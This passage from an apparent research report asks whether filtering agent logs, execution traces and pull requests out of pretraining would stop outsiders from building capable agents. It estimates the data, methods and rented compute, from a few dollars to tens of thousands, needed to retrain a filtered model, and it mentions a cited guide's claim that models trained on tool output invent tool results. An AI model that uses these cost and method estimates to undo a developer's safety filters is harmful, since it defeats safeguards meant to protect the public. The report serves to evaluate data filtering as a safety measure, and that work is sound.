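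These rules keep the Solver supplied with tasks on which some of its attempts succeed, which RL needs. After three rounds, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights had raised its average score on five tool-calling tests from about 25% to about 48%. The team also fine-tuned the same model on four existing datasets of 4,000 to 210,000 examples, and those versions scored between 43.6% and 46.1%. The method improved larger models less, adding about 4.5 points to the score of each of two models with 3 billion weights.

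*In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an even simpler approach that needs no SFT. The researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt at the start of RL, so that the model could imitate them and earn some rewards. They then gradually removed the examples, and the model kept using tools without them. The method worked for web search and running code. For an outsider, writing a few examples is far less work than collecting thousands of trajectories.

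These methods seriously weaken the case for filtering out tool-call formats, because a model that can read a tool's description can apparently learn to call it from its own practice. They are much weaker evidence about full agents, because the tests in *Tool-R0* check whether a call has the right tool and arguments, not whether an agent can complete a long job. A software repair may take fifty steps before any test passes, and giving partial credit for the steps is much harder when nobody knows in advance which ones are right. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists sparse rewards and the huge number of possible actions among the reasons RL has so far largely failed to get past the limits of the base model.

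The choice of starting models also limits how well these results apply to filtering. Acikgoz and colleagues, Zhai and colleagues, and the puzzle study all used instruction-tuned models, which had already been trained to follow instructions and produce structured output. A filtered base model would lack that training.

Qwen's base models were probably not free of agentic data either. Yandex compared a 35-billion-parameter Qwen base model with one of its own models, which had been trained for reasoning but without tool-use data. After the same SFT, the Yandex model did much worse on most agent benchmarks. Adding tool-use trajectories, some of them made from ordinary text by the GEM method, closed much of the gap. This suggests that Qwen's pretraining included similar data, though the evidence is indirect because the two models differ in many other ways. If it did, the "no midtraining" models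 in Jiang and colleagues' experiment may also have had an advantage over a model trained on thoroughly filtered data, and RL might improve the filtered model less.

*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) supports this concern. It observes that RL for tool use depends strongly on what the base model already knows about tools, that small or poorly prepared models often fail to benefit, and that good SFT data alone can give strong results. An outsider with a filtered model would therefore do best to start with demonstrations and then use RL. A direct test would give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same few thousand demonstrations, then train both with RL on long software tasks until their scores stopped rising.

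## How cheaply can an outsider supply the missing data?

To train a filtered model as an agent, an outsider needs demonstrations and the computing power to train on them, and neither is hard to get. Anyone can download more than a million agent trajectories, and training an 8-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of tool-use data would cost a few thousand dollars in rented computing. It is less clear how good the resulting agent would be, because most open models trained this way had probably already been exposed to agentic data.

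### Tool use before agent logs were common

Several early projects taught tool use to models that predate the spread of agent logs, so a base model evidently doesn't need such logs in its pretraining to learn simple tool use. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser. Meta's Toolformer (2023) trained the open model GPT-J on tool calls that GPT-J had written itself. AgentTuning and FireAct (both 2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on agent trajectories.

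These projects provide little evidence about today's agents. Many of their tasks were short, such as answering a question with a few searches, and all four came before SWE-bench Verified. They don't show whether a model with no agent logs in its pretraining could learn to repair software over fifty steps.

### A coding agent built on text from before 1931

A stricter test would start from a model that has barely encountered computers. Several groups train such models, using only historical text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares a number of them, including one whose text ends in 1875. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest. Talkie has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers and patents. The team also used the same architecture and amount of computation to train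 a second model on FineWeb.

Levine and colleagues tested whether historical models like talkie could learn Python from examples in the prompt. Each prompt included a few random Python functions, and each model had 100 attempts at each HumanEval problem. The historical models did far worse than the web-trained ones, although they improved slowly with size. Every correct program they wrote was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

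Fine-tuning improved the model further. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the Hugging Face user ricdomolm reports training talkie on 100,000 agent trajectories of software repair with eight Nvidia A100 chips. The same user's *talkie-web-coder* gives results for the twin after the same training. The test was 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| | Talkie | Web-trained twin |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in each run | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 31, 23, 23 |
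| Average score | 4.48% | 5.75% |

The 1.3-point gap is slightly less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Talkie's pretraining data contained essentially no code, software manuals or programming forums, and a filter on agent logs would remove far less. Yet after 100,000 demonstrations, talkie solved almost four-fifths as many tasks as its twin.

Both scores are so low, however, that the two agents may have learned the same few easy repairs. The gap could be wider on harder tasks or after more training. The twin is also a weak baseline, because FineWeb leaves out pages with curly brackets and therefore a lot of code.

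Two other differences between the models probably matter less. Talkie was trained on scanned pages full of transcription errors. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that training on such text gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same computing power, or 70% after simple cleaning. The errors should therefore have widened the gap between the models. Some later text got past the team's date filter, and talkie has some knowledge of the United Nations, but a few documents about the 1940s would not have taught it Python.

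Neither model is a useful agent. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists SWE-bench Verified scores in mini-SWE-agent, the harness ricdomolm used. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older programming model, scored 9.0%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2%. *mini-coder* reports that training on 400,000 similar trajectories raised the score of a Qwen model with only 4 billion weights from 4.0% to 26.8%.

The small Qwen model had four times as many demonstrations as the talkie models, but its lead probably comes more from a much larger pretraining corpus with plenty of code. If so, the quality of ordinary pretraining limits an agent more than a lack of agent logs does. A developer who filtered out only the logs would not remove the advantage that comes from the rest of the corpus.

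### Are 78 examples enough?

In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim about retraining with little data, arguing that a very small number of well-chosen demonstrations can produce strong agents. They used only 78, with 60 tasks drawn from the work of developers and researchers and 18 from GitHub pull requests. Four PhD students worked through the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5, trying each one until they succeeded. The trajectories averaged 42,400 tokens and totaled about 3.3 million, roughly a hundredth of the text used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack.

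The team fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a predecessor of GLM-5 with 355 billion weights. Its score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long programming and research tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning on 10,000 trajectories from an existing coding dataset instead raised the score only to 47.8%. Two other datasets, with 260 and 7,610 examples, lowered the score below the original 45.1%.

The gains elsewhere were much smaller:

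| Test | GLM-4.5 | After the 78 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AgencyBench | 45.1% | 73.5% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 36.8% | 45.6% |
| tau2-bench, airline | 28.0% | 34.0% |
| DS-1000 (data science code) | 33.6% | 36.6% |
| MBPP | 79.6% | 82.3% |
| HumanEval | 90.2% | 92.1% |
| SciCode, main problems (scientific code) | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| SciCode, sub-problems | 25.3% | 25.3% |

Without AgencyBench, the average gain is 3.4 points. The difference may be partly because the demonstrations closely resembled the AgencyBench tasks. As an example query, the paper describes a browser version of the board game Gomoku, built up in stages from the basic rules to a strong computer opponent. One of the ten AgencyBench tasks is almost the same. If the Gomoku query was among the 78, the model was trained on a task nearly the same as one it was tested on.

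The model also had to adapt to a new harness, SII CLI, which was the source of all the demonstrations. On the retail tasks, the original GLM-4.5 scored 52.6% without this harness and only 36.8% with it. After fine-tuning, the model scored 49.1% without it and 45.6% with it. Fine-tuning on the demonstrations recovered about half of the drop seen with the harness, but did not improve performance without it.

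Most importantly for filtering, GLM-4.5 was already a trained agent before Xiao and colleagues began. According to *GLM-4.5* (2025), the model's midtraining included problem reports, pull requests and "large-scale synthetic agent trajectories". Zhipu then fine-tuned it on millions of examples, some of them agent tasks, and trained it further with RL. The resulting model solved 64.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Xiao and colleagues' result therefore shows how few examples it takes to adapt a trained agent to a new kind of work. A filtered model would lack the earlier training that made their 78 examples sufficient.

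Weaker starting models need more data. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), training on 15,000 trajectories raised Qwen3-32B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 3.4% to 24.3%, and Qwen3-8B's from 2.5% to 11.8%. These are large gains for a modest dataset, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.0% on the same benchmark. The Qwen3 models had also already received general post-training, so they started ahead of a filtered base model.

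### The open supply of demonstrations

An outsider who needs thousands of trajectories can download them. Four public collections cover much of what a filter would remove.

| Collection | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| *TOUCAN* | 1,527,259 trajectories | Tool use with 495 real services |
| CoderForge-Preview | 258,000 trajectories | Software tasks, each checked with tests |
| MidTool-Mix | 20.3 billion tokens | Documents and code about tools, with synthetic examples |
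| *daVinci-Dev* | 73.1 billion tokens | GitHub pull requests and agent runs |

Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* is the most direct substitute for missing coding logs. Its trajectories cover 51,000 tasks from 1,655 repositories, and 155,000 of the trajectories passed the tests. After Together AI fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the collection, the model solved 59.4% of SWE-bench Verified. NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter model reached scores close to this with far more fine-tuning data, but the two starting models are too different for a precise comparison.

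*TOUCAN* is more useful for general tool calls, and its gains grew with model size. Fine-tuning raised the scores of instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on version 3 of BFCL by 3.2 points at 7 billion weights, 7.4 at 14 billion and 8.7 at 32 billion. The largest model scored 70.45%, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Preview.

*TOUCAN* generated its trajectories with GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-32B, teacher models that anyone can download. An outsider could run the same models to make more data even if every current dataset disappeared from the web, and no company could refuse or cut off access to the models.

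A useful corpus can contain only a small share of full trajectories. In MidTool-Mix, trajectories based on real tools and simulated environments supply 1.8 billion tokens, or 9%, according to Jiang and colleagues. Another 7.7 billion are questions, answers and tool-use examples that a language model wrote from documents. The remaining 10.8 billion are the documents and code themselves, which an outsider could skip if the filtered model had already trained on similar text.

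These collections mostly cover software and online services. Someone who wanted an agent for a company's private system or a piece of laboratory equipment would have to make new demonstrations. Mao, He and colleagues (2026), in *WEFT*, describe a way to do this from a tool's documentation:

1. A language model writes a working imitation of the tool, with its own database, and software tests it with normal and unusual calls.
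2. Another model writes small tasks with automatic checks, then combines them into longer jobs that involve several tools.
3. A stronger model attempts each job. If it fails at one part, the software restores the state before that part and retries only that.
4. The successful parts, joined together, become a demonstration for SFT.

The third step makes long demonstrations much easier to collect. Suppose a job has ten parts and the teacher succeeds at each one 80% of the time, independently. It would complete the whole job without a failure only about 11% of the time. If it had to start over after each failure, it would need an average of about 42 attempts at individual parts to produce one complete demonstration. If it could retry only the failed part, it would need an average of 12.5, or 1.25 per part.

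Mao and colleagues also ran the same jobs in three harnesses and found that this variety improved the trained models. An outsider could use the same method to address the weakness that NVIDIA found in unfamiliar harnesses. The largest *WEFT* model still completed only 45.99% of the tasks on Toolathlon-Verified and 26.50% on AutomationBench, two tests of long workflows. It started from Qwen3.5-35B, which already performs well in agent formats.

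### What the training costs

Training an 8-billion-weight model on the 20.3 billion tokens of MidTool-Mix takes about 9.7 × 10²⁰ operations, at the usual six operations per weight per token. One data-centre GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about 680 hours. Jiang and colleagues trained on 32 GPUs, which would finish in less than a day at that speed.

The table applies the same estimate to other training runs. The costs are based on an illustrative rental price of $3 per GPU-hour and scale in proportion to it.

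| Training run | Weights used per token | Tokens | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | 305 million | 9 | $26 |
| *mini-coder*, larger model | 4 billion | 5.5 billion | 92 | $280 |
| NVIDIA's shorter SFT, 30-billion-weight model | 3 billion | 33 billion | 410 | $1,200 |
| MidTool-Mix on an 8-billion-weight model | 8 billion | 20.3 billion | 680 | $2,000 |
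| NVIDIA's longer SFT, 30-billion-weight model | 3 billion | 100 billion | 1,250 | $3,800 |
| *daVinci-Dev* data on a 72-billion-weight model | 72 billion | 73.1 billion | 22,000 | $66,000 |
| GLM-4.5, all training before SFT and RL | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 3.1 million | $9.2 million |

Real runs take longer than estimated. The biology attack took 34 GPU-hours, nearly four times the estimate. At the same efficiency, training on MidTool-Mix would take about 2,600 GPU-hours and cost about $8,000. The estimate also leaves out attention, the part of the computation that compares tokens with one another. Attention takes more compute per token in long trajectories than in short documents. An outsider would probably also pay for a few failed runs.

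Even several times these amounts is tiny compared with the cost of pretraining. GLM-4.5 trained on more than 1,100 times as many tokens as MidTool-Mix contains, and used four times as many weights per token. An outsider who adds agentic data to a filtered model gets the developer's pretraining for free.

A rough estimate from NVIDIA's results in OpenHands is that a model midtrained without trajectories would need 52 to 96 billion tokens of SFT to match what the model midtrained with them achieved with 33 billion. By the same arithmetic, the extra 19 to 63 billion tokens would cost about $700 to $2,400 for the 30-billion-weight model. If more SFT failed to close the gap, the outsider could repeat NVIDIA's 100-billion-token midtraining for about $3,800, assuming similar data was available.

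### Why the biology budget is too small a test

NVIDIA's SFT used about 110 to 330 times as many tokens as the biology attack in *Deep Ignorance*. It used only about 47 to 140 times as much computing power, because NVIDIA's model uses fewer than half as many weights per token. But agent training can also work with a number of tokens close to that of the biology attack. In *Kimi-Dev*, about 400 million tokens of demonstrations were enough for a plain Qwen base model to solve roughly 38% of SWE-bench Verified. That model was ten times larger than the one in *Deep Ignorance* and may have seen agentic data in pretraining, so a filtered model might do worse.

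A researcher testing an agent-data filter should therefore start by retraining the filtered model on a few million tokens, as in *LIMI*, and go up to at least 100 billion. At the low end, the model might look very hard to retrain. But if it caught up with an unfiltered model by 5 billion tokens, the filter would have added a few hundred dollars to an outsider's costs. *No Second Run* (2026) used a similar number of tokens. Its 30-billion-weight model, trained with 6.33 billion tokens of SFT and no RL, averaged 58.4% across four tests of software, hacking and GPU programming, the highest average in a comparison with fully post-trained models. The model's pretraining data was presumably unfiltered, so the same SFT might do less for a filtered model.

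A university group, a small company or a determined hobbyist could pay for most of the runs in the table. The *daVinci-Dev* run would be too expensive for many individuals, but for hardly any organisation that already employs machine-learning engineers. Someone with a single data-centre GPU would need about four weeks for the MidTool-Mix run at the ideal speed. Someone with only a home computer could not train a large model on this scale, and would have to rely on prompting or a much smaller fine-tuning run.

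That person could also download an agent someone else had trained. ricdomolm published the talkie coding agent's weights, and the agent was downloaded 247 times in a month, according to its model page, despite scoring 4.48%. A strong filtered model would attract far more interest, including from people who could retrain it. Once one of them had done so and released the result, everyone else could use the agent without training anything.

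## Does filtering cost coding ability?

The harm to coding ability depends on how much the developer removes. A narrow filter removes only agent trajectories, which seems to do little harm to a model's ordinary programming. A wider filter also removes execution traces, which makes the model much worse at working out what a program will do. The widest filter also removes the issues, pull requests and code changes that people produce when they work on software, which makes the model worse at editing and repairing code. These conclusions come from developers who added each kind of data, so here too the effects of removing it are inferred.

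### Agent trajectories

Singhal and colleagues checked whether midtraining had harmed the general abilities of Nemotron 3.5 Super, the larger of their two models. They tested it before midtraining, after 25 billion tokens and after 65 billion. About a tenth of those tokens came from trajectories. Its code score fell from 80.8% to 80.0% and then to 79.6%. Its scores for general knowledge, mathematics and common sense moved by less than a point.

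The code score fell by 1.2 points with trajectories in the training data, though it should have risen if they taught a model much about ordinary programming. The drop is probably noise, since four more failures among HumanEval's 164 problems would be enough to cause it. On this measure, a developer would lose nothing by leaving the trajectories out.

The code score is a narrow measure, though. It averages HumanEval and MBPP, which test one short Python function at a time. In the shopping basket example, the model would be given a one-sentence description of `total` and have to write its five lines. It would not have to find the faulty file, read someone else's code or avoid breaking another part of the program. As the low correlations with SWE-bench scores suggested, such tests are a poor measure of ability on larger software tasks.

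The check also covers the whole midtraining mix. A fifth of that mix was old pretraining data, which the team included to preserve general ability. A small benefit from the trajectories could therefore have offset a small loss from something else.

Training a model for agent work can make it worse at other tasks. The team midtrained the smaller model, Lightning, at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. After 100 billion tokens, its score on the mathematics test MATH-500 fell from 79.7% to 78.8% at the lowest rate and to 61.7% at the highest. The team still used the highest rate for its main Lightning runs, to favour agentic gains. A developer who left out the agentic data and skipped this stage would avoid that loss, but the loss probably came from training on the whole mix at a high learning rate, and the trajectories may have contributed little.

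Meta separated the effects of different kinds of data more cleanly while developing its Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion parameters. *CWM* (2025) reports that the team first pretrained a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens. The team then made four versions of it, each with another trillion tokens of midtraining followed by SFT. Each version's midtraining mix added one kind of data to the previous version's mix.

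| Midtraining data | Predicting outputs | Finding inputs | Loss on correct repairs | Loss on agent runs | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three kinds | 45.4% | 44.1% | 0.64 | 0.39 | 14.6% |
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and execution traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 0.54 | 0.38 | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, execution traces and agent trajectories | 74.5% | 54.8% | 0.54 | 0.29 | 22.1% |

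The input and output columns come from CruxEval, a set of 800 short Python functions. The model has to predict what a function returns for a given input, or find an input that makes it return a given value. The losses are for text from SWE-bench Verified, and lower is better. Only the last column shows results after SFT.

The last two rows show the effect of the trajectories. Meta generated 3 million of them by having language models fix both real problems and planted bugs in about 3,150 repositories. Adding them raised the SWE-bench score by 3.7 points and made agent runs much easier for the model to predict. The loss on correct repairs did not change, and output prediction improved by only 0.6 points. A developer who filters out trajectories would hope for the reverse, a weaker agent that still knows as much about code.

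The 3.3-point gain in finding inputs may mean that filtering also weakens coding ability outside agent work, but with 800 questions, a difference that size could easily arise by chance. Each version was also trained only once, and an agent that solves about a fifth of the tasks is weak by current standards. The comparison is still the best available evidence that training on trajectories mostly improves agent work.

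### Execution traces

Execution traces are easy to make in Python because the language has tracing built in. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) explains that the interpreter can call a tracing function whenever a program enters a function, reaches a new line, returns a value or raises an error. The tracing function saves the current line and the values of the variables.

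Meta turned such recordings into training text. Each example starts with the source code and a marker showing where the trace begins. The text then alternates between the state of the variables and the line that Python runs next, with dots in place of any value that has not changed. When the loop in the basket function moves to the next price, the trace shows the new value of `p` and dots for `s`. The model learns to predict the whole sequence from the source code.

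The team traced more than 120 million functions, using inputs generated partly by random testing and partly by a language model. It also traced solutions to programming contests and the test suites of over 21,000 repositories. It then had another language model retell 75 million traces in plain English, hoping this would help the skill carry over to ordinary reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter model was pretrained on 8 trillion tokens and midtrained on 5 trillion. Project-specific data made up 30% of the midtraining mix, or about 1.5 trillion tokens.

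In the comparison of 8-billion-parameter models, adding execution traces raised output prediction accuracy from 44.6% to 73.9%, by far the largest effect in the table. A developer who filtered out traces should expect to lose most of that gain. The SWE-bench score barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%, and the loss on correct repairs fell by only 0.01.

An earlier study, *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025), found much the same. Models trained on large numbers of automatically generated traces became better at predicting outputs but showed "no conclusive improvements on downstream coding benchmarks". The researchers suggest that those benchmarks may not depend much on tracking a program's state.

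A model trained on almost nothing but traces can predict the results of short programs fairly well, which shows how specialised the skill is. Beck and colleagues trained a model with 1.8 billion weights from scratch on 150 billion tokens of traces, with no web text or separate code collection. It predicted 57.7% of CruxEval outputs correctly, more than Meta's 8-billion-weight model did without traces, although the prompts differed. The smaller model's score fell to 48.0% when the prompt did not point to the line that returns the answer. Beck and colleagues leave program repair and agentic coding to future work.

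These results make execution traces a poor target for a filter. In Meta's comparison, removing them would have taken away a useful ability, predicting what code returns, without weakening the agent at all. Models that only answer questions, the kind that supporters of filtering want to release, need this ability more than agents do. An agent can run `total([4, 3, 2])` to get the result, while a model that only answers questions has to work it out from the code.

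An outsider could also replace the traces without a stronger model, because running a program produces correct traces. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes a newer collection of 1.3 million traced programs in 14 languages, with 7.4 billion tokens. To build it, *CodeAlchemy* ran each program three times and discarded about three-quarters of the files because their traces were empty or differed between runs.

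Traces might help an agent in a way that Meta's comparison missed. The 8-billion-parameter models had no RL, and one of the team's hopes was that learning how programs run would give RL a better starting point. The finished 32-billion-parameter model went through RL and solved 53.9% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per problem, but Meta did not train a version of it without traces.

### Where trace-trained models go wrong

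Even a model trained on this many traces predicts some programs' outputs incorrectly, which limits how much predictive ability a filter would remove. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined the errors of Meta's finished model, which correctly predicted 85.0% of outputs on CruxEval and 91.4% on programs from HumanEval.

Some failures came from the length of the traces. The model writes out a new state after every line, so a short function with a long loop can use up the 8,000-token limit before the trace is complete. The model hit the limit in 4.1% of the HumanEval cases and gave a wrong answer in 4.5%.

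Strings made up 46% of the correct outputs on CruxEval but 73% of the errors. Rahmani attributes this to tokenization. The separator "-." is a single token on its own, but inside "a-.-.b" the same characters end up in different tokens, so the model can fail to find the separator when a program splits the string there.

Rahmani tested this explanation by nesting simple operations. With numbers, lists and other non-string types, the model got all 70 examples right at five levels of nesting. With string operations, accuracy fell from 75% at two levels to 25% at five. The model averaged 95.3% on the same string operations one at a time, so it should have scored about 79% at five levels (0.953⁵) if the errors were independent. The intermediate strings must therefore have made each later step harder.

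Long programs caused a different problem. In one test, the model had to track five variables through up to 128 reassignments. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, mostly because it wrote the wrong next line of the program. When Rahmani supplied the correct line each time, the model still had the right values in 90% of cases after 128 steps.

Real software handles a lot of text and often runs for far more than 128 steps. The ability that a trace filter removes is therefore most reliable on short programs that work with numbers and lists. It is useful for teaching or for checking a small function, but it cannot replace running a large program. This may be one reason the traces improved SWE-bench results so little.

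### Learning to predict tool responses

Agent trajectories also contain a tool's response to each action. Some developers train the model to predict these responses as well as the agent's actions, hoping it will learn how its environment behaves. Meta trained its model to predict about half of the responses and masked the rest because they were too repetitive.

Singhal and colleagues midtrained Lightning twice on the same 100 billion tokens, once with the loss masked on tool responses and once without, and gave both versions the same SFT. The masked version, which learned to predict only the agent's own turns, solved 37.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 27.5% for the version that also learned to predict the responses. With three attempts at each task, the scores were 53.0% and 41.6%.

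A ten-point gap is too large to dismiss as noise, even with one training run of each version. Singhal and colleagues suggest that long, messy tool output takes up capacity that the model needs for learning actions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, argues that training on tool output also teaches a model to make up a plausible result when it should call the tool and read the real one. The guide reports no experiment to support this, but a researcher could easily count how often each of NVIDIA's versions invented a response.

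The contrast with execution traces probably arises because traces are more predictable. The source code determines the next state of a simple program, so the model can learn a rule for predicting it. No such rule predicts the contents of an unfamiliar file that an agent opens.

Some of the benefit that developers credit to learning about the environment may come from the training process itself. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained agents with rewards for predicting the next observation, but replaced the true observations with mismatched ones, so the rewards contained no information about the environment. The agents still solved a wider range of tasks in 64 attempts. On VisualWebArena, a test of work on websites with images, training with random rewards raised the share of tasks solved in 64 attempts by 14.3% relative to the base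 model.

Ordinary pretraining applies no loss masking to the agent logs it picks up from the web, so filtering them out may reduce coding ability less than the results for carefully masked trajectories suggest. There would probably still be some loss, since Meta's model gained 3.7 points from trajectories with only half of the responses masked. NVIDIA's test had no version without trajectories, so it does not show whether unmasked logs are worse than none.

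### Records of people's software work

A filter that removes pull requests, code changes and other records of people's work takes away much more. In Meta's comparison, adding pull requests lowered the loss on correct repairs from 0.64 to 0.55, while the other two kinds of data barely changed it. Pull requests also raised the SWE-bench score by 4.0 points, slightly more than agent trajectories did later.

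Removing pull requests seems to weaken a model as an agent about as much as removing trajectories does. But the model also learns from pull requests what a good repair looks like, and programmers who never use an agent need it to know that too. If one of them pasted the faulty basket function into a chat window and asked what was wrong with it, a model that had never trained on real repairs would probably answer less well.

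The 4-point gain is larger than NVIDIA's gain of less than a point from natural records alone. Lightning may have learned the same things from NVIDIA's SFT on strong agent demonstrations. It may also have learned more about software from its original pretraining than Meta's smaller model did.

Data on code changes had a much clearer effect on NVIDIA's file-rebuilding test, where exact copies rose from 1.3% to 29.8%. The average distance from the correct text, where 0 is a perfect copy, fell from 0.507 to 0.150. The training data contained 733,705 examples of edits to several files at once and 377,618 single-file histories, with a median of three changes each.

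Few people ask an assistant to rebuild a file from its history, so the test exaggerates the practical loss. But keeping track of edits matters to programmers as well as to agents, for example when someone renames a function in one file and asks the model to update four others.

This loss would be easy to repair. Calculated the same way as the earlier cost estimates, the 10-billion-token training run in that experiment would take about 125 GPU-hours and cost under $400. In a longer run with only 3% code changes in the mix, the model still rebuilt 21.5% of the files after 100 billion tokens. Both honest users and people who wanted an agent could therefore pay to restore the ability.

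Ordinary writing about programming also matters. Yandex collected 245 billion tokens of web pages on the subject and had a language model produce another 200 billion by rewriting them as textbook chapters, blog posts, lecture notes and similar texts. It added both sets to pretraining, then gave the models trained with and without them the same SFT.

| Test | What it measures | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
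| FixEval | Repairing faulty programs | 14.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, five attempts | Solving programming-contest problems | 6.5 |
| MBPP and EvalPlus | Writing short functions | 2 to 3.5 |

The gain in repairing programs was at least four times the gain in writing short functions. A developer who removed this text and checked the model only with MBPP would miss most of the damage. The figures are an upper limit on how much coding ability a filter would remove, because only some of these pages contain commands and results or other agentic-looking text. Yandex also tested the pages and the rewrites together, so the contribution of the original pages is unknown.

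Tests of short functions miss much of the effect of filtering out development records, partly because scores on them depend on a different kind of data. *UltraData-Code* (2026) compares ways of choosing Python files for 10 billion tokens of further training. Choosing files for their algorithms gave an average score on HumanEval, MBPP and stricter versions of both that was 13.1 points higher than choosing them for code quality alone. Even a broad filter on development records would leave files of algorithms in the corpus, so the model could keep its HumanEval score while losing much of what it needs to work on a large project.

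### Removing code altogether

Removing all code, the broadest possible filter, would harm other abilities as well as programming. Studies from 2023 and 2024 examined how code in pretraining affects these abilities, and the 2024 study put the best share of code for reasoning in ordinary language at about 25%. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which mainly compares existing models, revises this to 15–25%. Models tend to reason worse about ordinary text below that range, and their reasoning also starts to decline above it.

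The existing models differ in many ways besides their share of code, so the exact range is uncertain. The researchers also looked at the balance of code and prose in small models with 460 million weights, but only a tenth of the way through training. A model meant mainly for programming will usually need a larger share of code than is best for prose. Meta pretrained its Code World Model on a mix with about 30% code, then raised the share of general code to 40% in midtraining.

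Talkie can write only very limited Python, which gives an idea of what happens when pretraining includes no code, but it is an extreme case because its training data also had no modern text of any kind. A developer who wants a programming assistant cannot remove code, and removing it might weaken reasoning even in a model meant only for answering questions.

### How much to remove

Meta's table suggests what to filter first if a developer wants a good programming assistant that makes a poor agent. The developer should start by removing trajectories, because they added 3.7 points on SWE-bench Verified and almost nothing on the other coding measures. Execution traces should stay. Pull requests and code changes are a harder choice because they improve both agentic ability and programming help, so removing them will make the product worse.

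Meta and NVIDIA measured these effects by adding data in midtraining. Nobody has measured how much coding ability a model would lose if a developer removed the data from all of pretraining, so an equal loss is only an inference. As with agent skill, the loss could be larger than these comparisons suggest. It could also be smaller for a large model, which has more ways to learn the same skill from other text.

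The loss in coding ability from removing trajectories is also small only if the filter removes nothing else. Meta and NVIDIA could leave out exactly their trajectories because they had made or collected them as separate datasets, but a filter on web text makes mistakes. In the earlier 10-billion-document example, the filter removed harmless text about half the size of Yandex's entire collection of programming pages, and much of that text was probably about software. An imprecise filter for agent logs could therefore do some of the same damage as a deliberately broad one.

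A developer can test whether filtering reduces coding ability by training two small models, one on the filtered corpus and one on the same corpus with an equal amount of text removed at random. The two would probably score similarly on HumanEval and MBPP. The comparison should also include repairing faulty programs, completing code that depends on other files, and tracking a file through a series of edits, since evidence from Yandex and NVIDIA suggests that losses would appear there first.
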